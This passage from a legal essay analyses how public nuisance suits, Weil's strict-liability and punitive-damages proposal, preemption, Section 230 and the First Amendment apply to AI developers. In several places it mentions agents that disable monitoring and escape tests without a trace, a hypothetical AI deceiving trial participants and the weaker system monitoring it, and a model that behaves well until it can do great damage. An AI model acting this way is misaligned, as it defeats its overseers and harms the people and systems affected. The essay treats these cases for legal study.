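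Audits are feasible if the judge decides in advance what the auditor will measure, such as how many agents reach an outside network. New Mexico's proposed monitor would have chosen both what to measure and what level was acceptable. An auditor of an AI developer would also need records that the agents cannot alter. Some of OpenAI's agents could disable monitoring, and agents that can do this might escape without leaving a trace in the company's own logs.

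A halt to training would be much harder to get, because it resembles closing the factory. The developer's competitors would also carry on training, which is the kind of unfairness that worried Biedscheid. A halt that ends as soon as the developer passes a containment test is more modest, and a judge might order one if nothing less would contain the agents.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but a recall is nearly useless once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A judge could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but could not retrieve the copies already made. An abatement fund would be more practical, and could, for example, help hospitals fix the software flaws that the model is good at exploiting.

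Judges can supervise technical orders with help. A committee of three software experts helped enforce the 2002 judgment in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft. In New Mexico, Meta must report to the court twice a year, and the state can ask for further relief or penalties if the company falls short. The speed of AI development is a bigger problem, because a five-year order that specifies a security method could be obsolete within a year. An order that specifies a result, such as keeping test agents off outside networks, would stay useful longer.

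A state's territory also limits what its courts can achieve. The New Mexico orders apply only to users in the state. Before the ruling, Meta had warned that the state's demands could make it "impractical for Meta to operate in New Mexico," according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. Blocking a state's residents from using an AI company's chatbot would protect them from the chatbot but not from agents that escape from a test elsewhere. California is in a better position than most states because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

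Even a large abatement fund may not deter a rich company much. The two New Mexico judgments against Meta total $942 million, while the company's 2025 profit was about $60 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The judgments cost Meta less than six days' profit. In October New Mexico won a far larger penalty, $25 billion, in a separate privacy case, but Knauth and Novak Jones report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (2026) that experts expect a reduction on appeal. The size of an abatement fund also depends on what the repairs cost, so if a dangerous test happens to do little damage, the fund will be small, however bad the outcome could have been.

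### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, wants AI developers to pay damages that reflect how bad the outcome could have been. His proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), depends on three changes to the law that governs ordinary injury suits: strict liability, a new use of punitive damages, and compulsory insurance.

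#### Strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer that followed every established safety practice would owe nothing if its model still injured a bystander. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so the risk that remains after reasonable care could be large. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence law gives developers no reason to reduce that risk, for example by inventing better safety methods.

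Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, as the law already does for blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of keeping a pet tiger. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is, and how valuable it is to society (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

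Developing the most advanced AI models could count as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability, because only a few companies do it and the danger may persist however careful they are. But courts rarely add activities to this category, and they usually don't apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. Harm from a model that escapes during testing would therefore be a better first case than harm from a model the developer has already released.

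#### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Strict liability cannot make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system. Weil calls these risks *uninsurable*. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. He proposes charging developers for the uninsurable risk when a smaller accident shows that they were taking it.

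Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part, and deceives the weaker AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

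An award of $2 billion fully charges the developer for the risk only if an accident that leads to such a lawsuit was certain to happen. If it was not, the award has to be larger:

punitive award = expected uninsurable loss ÷ probability of a compensable accident

Suppose that releasing a model carries $1 billion of expected uninsurable loss and a 1-in-10 chance of an accident small enough for the developer to pay for. The award after that accident should be $10 billion. Before release, the developer then faces an expected cost of $1 billion (a 1-in-10 chance of paying $10 billion), which equals the risk it imposes on everyone else.

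The size of the award creates a constitutional problem. If the accident itself cost $50 million, the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At 9 to 1, the jury in the illustration could award at most $450 million in punitive damages. The developer's expected punitive payment would be $45 million, less than 5 percent of the risk.

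Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual loss, and its main opinion took into account the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in 2007 the Court ruled that juries cannot use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and most of the possible victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Legislation could remove another obstacle, the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, but it could not override the constitutional limits.

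#### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

A developer might also try to avoid the award without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose the developer in the illustration finds a cheap fix that cuts the chance of the small accident from 10 percent to 1 percent but does nothing about the catastrophe. If the award stayed at $10 billion, the expected punitive payment would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The formula would raise the award to $100 billion to make up for this, but that could be more than the developer can pay.

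Weil would therefore have juries award higher punitive damages when the best ways to prevent an accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk of catastrophe, and lower ones for accidents such as an ordinary dosing error. In the clinical trial, forbidding the AI system to recruit patients would prevent the accident but leave the system just as deceptive. Making it honest would help prevent the accident and reduce the uninsurable risk. Weil's rule makes sense in theory, but jurors would have to estimate how much a precaution would have changed the likelihood of a catastrophe if the developer had taken it.

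#### Insurance

Weil also wants legislatures to require liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it at a price the developer could afford, or show that it had enough capital to cover itself. The developer would pay for the risk from the day of release rather than after a lawsuit, and the insurer would have its own reasons to be cautious.

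This part of the plan needs careful drafting because some states, including California, do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

### The case against relying on lawsuits

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should support regulation instead of replacing it. They point out that a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to avoid harms it couldn't fully pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages to solve this problem, but they work only if smaller accidents are reasonably likely to come first. If the chance of a smaller accident in the illustration were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might cause no smaller accidents. Weil concedes that his scheme would work badly in that case, although he sees no strong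 reason to expect an AI system to behave that way.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If one expert in the clinical trial case said 0.2 percent and another said 0.002 percent, the award could be $2 billion or $20 million. Weil replies that mistakes are tolerable as long as juries do not consistently err in one direction, and that regulators have to make similar estimates earlier, with less evidence. Regulators cannot avoid the problem, but they can require a developer to protect its model's weights from theft without knowing the probability of catastrophe to within a factor of a hundred. A jury under Weil's proposal would need a specific probability to calculate the award.

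Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that lawsuits take years, that most settle without creating new law, and that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. Weil agrees that waiting for judges could take too long. He wants legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance, and he relies on insurers to restrain overconfident developers. That is a good answer if insurers will sell the policies. If they can't price the risk, compulsory insurance bars any developer that cannot self-insure from releasing its models.

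Strict liability could also discourage useful work, because developers do not capture all the benefits of AI but would have to pay for all the harm. Weil would address this by subsidizing beneficial research. He also accepts that liability cannot stop foreign developers from taking risks, and *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that it does not solve public good problems.

Ramakrishnan and his co-authors suggest keeping negligence but letting legislatures define what reasonable care requires. Developers could have a duty to evaluate their models for dangerous behavior, install safeguards and protect the weights. One of their hypothetical cases, from 2024, resembles the later Hugging Face attack. In the hypothetical, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The victims could plausibly win under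 existing negligence law, without any of Weil's changes.

Their approach is easier for courts to adopt, but it does not make a careful developer pay for the risk that remains. Negligence law can also discourage companies from investigating dangers, because the records might help someone sue them. The three suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or using strict liability in some cases, so their position is closer to Weil's than their disagreement over regulation suggests.

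Public nuisance and Weil's scheme would apply at different times and to different plaintiffs:

| | Public nuisance | Weil's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Usually an attorney general or local government | People whom an AI system has injured |
| When | While the harm continues, or beforehand if it is highly probable | After an accident small enough for the developer to pay for |
| What the plaintiff must prove | The developer caused an unreasonable interference with a public right | The AI system caused the injury, and its use carried an uninsurable risk related to the accident |
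| Who gets the money | A fund for repairs, if the judge orders one | The injured people, and possibly an AI safety fund |
| What it deters | Continuing the dangerous conduct | Taking catastrophic risks that smaller accidents are likely to reveal |

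## Defences from regulation, Section 230 and the First Amendment

A state that proves every element of public nuisance can still lose if a law passed by Congress or the state's own legislature overrides its claim. Because chatbots produce words, AI developers can also invoke the First Amendment and Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from liability for content that other people supply.

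### Displacement and preemption

Federal judges have developed a small body of their own nuisance law, mainly for pollution that crosses state lines. When Congress passes a statute on the same matter, the statute replaces the judges' law. Lawyers call this displacement. When federal law overrides *state* law, they call it preemption, and courts want clearer evidence that Congress intended it.

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and New York City asked a federal court to limit five power companies' carbon dioxide emissions, arguing that the companies' contribution to global warming was a public nuisance. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had displaced the federal nuisance claim by giving the Environmental Protection Agency authority to regulate these emissions, whether or not the agency used that authority. The Court did not decide whether the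 states could sue under state law.

Florida and California are suing OpenAI under state law, so displacement does not affect their claims. It would matter if a state asked a federal court to apply judge-made federal law to AI agents that attack computers across state lines. Congress has not given any agency authority over AI testing like the EPA's authority over emissions. If it did, that authority would probably displace the federal claim even before the agency wrote any rules.

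Preemption is a greater danger to the states' lawsuits. OpenAI has already argued that federal law preempts Florida's consumer protection claims, according to a state motion quoted in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). The federal court sent that case back to state court, but OpenAI can raise preemption again there as a defense.

A developer might also argue, as oil companies have, that federal law preempts the claims. In March 2026 the Maryland Supreme Court threw out Baltimore's climate nuisance suit partly on that ground. *Public Nuisance & the First Amendment* (Andrews 2026) recounts that the court considered worldwide emissions far outside a state's or city's traditional responsibilities. AI developers also operate worldwide, but federal law does not yet cover AI testing as extensively as it covered air pollution. California's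 request is also more local than Baltimore's, since it concerns tests run by a company headquartered in the state.

#### Where federal law stands in December 2026

No federal statute generally preempts state AI law, although supporters of preemption have repeatedly tried to pass one. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption provision from a budget bill, and an attempt to add one to the annual defense bill failed that December, as Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

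President Trump then signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Next Web (2026). An executive order alone cannot override state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The order also told the president's advisers to propose preemption legislation with an exception for state laws on child safety, among others (The Regulatory Review, *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, 2026). That exception would help Florida more than California.

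In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, federal law would require developers to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July the two introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks the change could bring a federal standard.

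#### Would preemption reach nuisance claims?

Whether a federal ban on state AI regulation would also block nuisance lawsuits depends on the wording of the statute. A Senate Commerce Committee analysis warns that a ban on states "regulating" AI would also block lawsuits under common law, which judges make case by case. The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar wording. In 2008 it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred an injured patient's lawsuit, because an award of damages in effect imposes a requirement. But in 2002 it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not stop a family from suing over an unguarded propeller.

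Some bills try to avoid the problem by explicitly protecting common law. According to the National Law Review, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a Senate proposal, would preempt state laws on how developers manage catastrophic risk but would leave "generally applicable" law, including common law, alone. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, says "generally applicable" is supposed to describe laws that do not single out AI, but finds no agreement on how to treat a general law that burdens AI much more than other technologies.

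Public nuisance law is very general and covers gravel heaps as well as chatbots. However, an order telling OpenAI how to contain its agents applies only to AI, and a developer could argue that Congress meant to block such orders rather than the general rule behind them. A clause protecting common law would not completely answer this argument. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, despite such a clause, because the suit conflicted with a federal plan that let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. If a federal agency let AI developers choose among several containment methods, a state court order requiring a particular method could create the same conflict.

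Specialists also disagree about how broad the June draft's preemption is. Bullock calls it "sweeping," while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls it "extremely narrow."

### Is obeying a safety statute a defense?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer could do both and its agents could still escape.

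Complying with safety regulations would help a developer but probably would not defeat a nuisance claim. Courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. California also has a rule that nothing done under the express authority of a statute can be a nuisance, but its courts apply the rule narrowly. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that laws authorizing Los Angeles to run an airport did not protect the city from nuisance claims over the noise. SB 53 gives a developer even less protection, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not authorize a dangerous test. The waste company in *Wilsonville* had to dig up its waste even though it had state permits for the site itself.

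A developer that broke SB 53 would be in a worse position if the violation was related to the escape.

### States that have narrowed the claim themselves

A state legislature can end these arguments by changing the definition of nuisance, as Ohio's did indirectly. After the state's Supreme Court let Cincinnati sue gun makers for nuisance in 2002, legislators amended the product liability statute to abolish such claims. In 2024 the same court held that the amended statute also barred two counties' nuisance claims against pharmacy chains over opioids, even though the counties wanted abatement rather than damages. A federal judge had ordered the chains to pay about $650 million to abate the opioid crisis.

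Montana took a more direct approach in 2025 with H.B. 791, which excludes public nuisance claims about the design, manufacture, distribution, sale or marketing of products, as Dechert's *States Consider Options To Curtail Public Nuisance Suits* (2026) explains. Andrews lists new laws in Kansas and Utah as similar reforms. Indiana legislators have considered a bill that would let the state, but not its cities or school districts, sue for public nuisance.

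These laws can force people suing over chatbots to choose between product liability and public nuisance claims. Plaintiffs usually want a court to call a chatbot a product, because a manufacturer can then be strictly liable for its defects. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. In Montana, a plaintiff who persuaded a court that a chatbot is a product would lose the nuisance claim. The developer would need the chatbot to be a product to block the nuisance claim and a service to avoid strict liability.

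A product exclusion applies less clearly to an agent that escapes from a test, because nobody has sold it. But Montana's exclusion covers design, so a developer could argue that testing a model is part of designing it. That reading would also protect a paint company that poisoned a river while experimenting with new pigments, which Montana's legislators surely did not intend.

### Who should define a public right?

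Statutory product exclusions do much of what Merrill wants judges to do without a statute. In the past, legislatures often avoided the unpredictability he objects to, and kept policy choices away from judges, by naming particular nuisances, such as growing black currant bushes or selling liquor. Merrill would not object on these grounds if a legislature declared opioids a nuisance, but he thinks no reasonable legislature would, and that prosecutors should not get a similar result from a judge.

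He also distrusts the way states finance these cases. A state can hire a private law firm that takes a share of the winnings, which gives the firm a reason to look for rich defendants instead of the worst nuisances.

Kendrick sorts the objections to modern public nuisance suits into three groups: the suits depart from tradition, they do not fit the form of a tort, and courts are the wrong institution to decide them. Kendrick argues that none of these is a reason to abandon the claim.

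Kendrick's defense depends on a failure of regulation, and there is some evidence that AI regulation has failed. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs. But Kendrick's case is weaker in California, where the legislature has passed SB 53. Merrill could say that legislators chose to require disclosure and reporting, and that a judge who adds rules on containment is rewriting their compromise. The best answer is that a law requiring a company to report escapes does not imply permission to let them happen.

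Merrill's objection has more force against Florida. He wants legislators to decide questions such as whether a chatbot's benefits justify its harms. Legislators have already made it a crime to break into other people's computers. OpenAI may not have committed that crime, which requires intent, but a judge who orders it to contain its agents is not inventing a new public policy.

Merrill's argument is mainly about what the law should be. Defendants have often claimed that nuisance statutes are unconstitutionally vague, and by Merrill's own account they have usually lost.

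### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. A website that hosts a reader's libelous comment cannot be liable for it, even though a newspaper that prints the same text as a letter can be.

The main question is who created the content. The statute counts anyone responsible for creating or developing information "in whole or in part," so a service and its user can both be responsible. A federal appeals court applied this test in 2008 to Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, so it had no immunity for those questions and answers. It kept its immunity for what users chose to write in an open comment box.

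The best argument for protecting chatbots under Section 230 is that they resemble search engines. Google's software makes the short preview under each search result by joining pieces of a web page. One preview misleadingly put a man's name next to words about a sex crime from a different court case, and in 2016 an appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. A chatbot also learns from text other people wrote and responds to a prompt the user wrote. If a user asks it to summarize a web page that recommends a dangerous diet, the harmful advice comes from someone else.

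But a chatbot usually writes new sentences, while a search preview copies existing words. When a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager that he doesn't owe anyone his survival, as ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine, the developer cannot name another author. Rinkerman describes a suit against OpenAI in which the estate of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting makes this argument to pre-empt a Section 230 defence. The estate contrasts ChatGPT, which it says reasons and analyzes, with a passive store of other people's information. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

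The plaintiffs have the better argument when the model composed the harmful text. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, and a developer will find it hard to avoid that definition even if the user's prompt and the training data also contributed.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of authorship by suing over a product's design. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable on that theory in 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* concludes that Section 230 offers no safe harbor from design claims. That is too simple. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not bar the state's nuisance claim against Meta, but he still refused to restrict recommendation algorithms, partly because of Section 230. Eric Goldman, a law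 professor at Santa Clara, warns that the legal pressure on design will force social media companies to change their core services, as quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit, as it had barred earlier suits over songs, films and video games.

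In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

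*Garcia* is a weak precedent because Conway ruled at an early stage and refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026. Later rulings on social media have not settled the question either. In November 2025 a divided federal appeals court let Florida enforce restrictions on minors' social media accounts, treating them as neutral rules about a type of platform. In 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let a public nuisance claim against Meta proceed without deciding Meta's First Amendment defense.

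Courts will probably come to treat at least some chatbot output as protected speech. If a state ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from criticizing the governor, almost everyone would see a First Amendment problem, even though no human would have written the criticism.

#### The objection to nuisance orders

Andrews, general counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise advocacy group, thinks that calling speech a nuisance evades the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected an early attempt in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), where the state had used a nuisance law to shut down a scandalous newspaper. An order to remove a nuisance such as a gravel heap is harmless, but an order to stop speech is a *prior restraint*, a ban on speaking in advance. Andrews adds that a judge deciding whether speech is "unreasonable" has to weigh its harm to society against its benefits, which the Court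 has refused to accept as a general test for protecting speech.

Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, makes a similar objection to the Meta ruling. He thinks it is dangerous for states to use nuisance law to get judges to redesign services whose business is speech.

The usual reply is that design is conduct rather than speech. Andrews accepts that some design is not expressive but thinks courts must draw the line carefully. One way is to ask whether a judge would have to read the chatbot's conversations to know if the company had obeyed a court order. A judge could check without reading them that the chatbot verifies users' ages or sends no notifications overnight. An order that forbids the chatbot to romanticize suicide would require reading them, because compliance depends on what the chatbot says.

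Age checks still raise First Amendment problems, since they can burden adults who want to read lawful material. But in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites, applying a less demanding test than it uses for most content-based restrictions.

### A chatbot's harmful advice

The Section 230 and First Amendment defences are strongest when a state sues over what a chatbot told someone. Section 230 would help mainly when the chatbot repeated another source, while the First Amendment could also help when the chatbot wrote the text itself.

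Courts have usually protected publishers from liability when readers come to harm. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. OpenAI could compare a chatbot's mistaken medical advice to a mistake in that book. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot can respond to a particular user's situation and questions, which the encyclopedia's publisher could not do for its readers.

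The First Amendment gives much less protection to deliberate help with a crime. In 1997 another appeals court allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede that it intended to help the university shooter, so Florida would need to show why unintended help should lose protection too.

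Cases involving suicide are harder still. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the state's bans on *advising* and *encouraging* suicide but upheld its ban on *assisting* it. Under that distinction, a chatbot that explained how to tie a noose might have no protection, while one that only agreed that life was hopeless might have some. A judge might be less protective of a chatbot talking to a child, but the Minnesota decision shows that the First Amendment can protect even cruel and dangerous speech.

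Florida would therefore do best to ask for orders about how the service operates rather than what ChatGPT says. A judge could require age checks, limits on how long minors can use ChatGPT, or a system that alerts a trained person when a user seems to be in danger. The alert system is the most vulnerable to legal challenge because it would respond to what users write, though it would not forbid anyone to say anything.

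The state's deception claims also face less difficulty under the First Amendment, which, as Andrews acknowledges, does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for children when it knew otherwise, it could not defend the advertisements as free speech.

### An agent's break-in

Section 230 and the First Amendment offer little protection to a developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital is complaining about the intrusion, not about anything the developer published. Even if a court treated the agent's commands as information, Section 230 would not apply because the agent produced them itself. The First Amendment doesn't protect the intrusion just because the agent typed commands to get in, as it doesn't protect a burglary just because the burglar talked a guard into opening the door.

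Most of the orders California might want are safe for the same reason. A judge can require a developer to keep test agents off the internet without restricting what anyone may say. Compulsory disclosure needs more care, because the government may require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the time of an escape and the systems it affected, but has much less power to make them take a side in a scientific dispute. Andrews cites a 2023 ruling against California's cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller whose dangers scientists dispute. By the same reasoning, a judge could make OpenAI report every escape but probably could not make it warn customers that AI may cause human extinction.

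Developers could also object when a state uses their public warnings against them. The First Amendment protects lobbying, so a court could not hold OpenAI liable for asking Congress to regulate AI or for opposing a bill. But courts can generally use statements as evidence of what the speaker knew, so California could still cite OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks.

The First Amendment matters again if a state asks a judge to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are further from ordinary speech than that code was, since no human can read them and learn much. A state would have a good chance of defending an order that covered only a model with a proven ability to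 break into computers, but a much worse chance of defending one that stopped researchers from publishing papers about how such models work.
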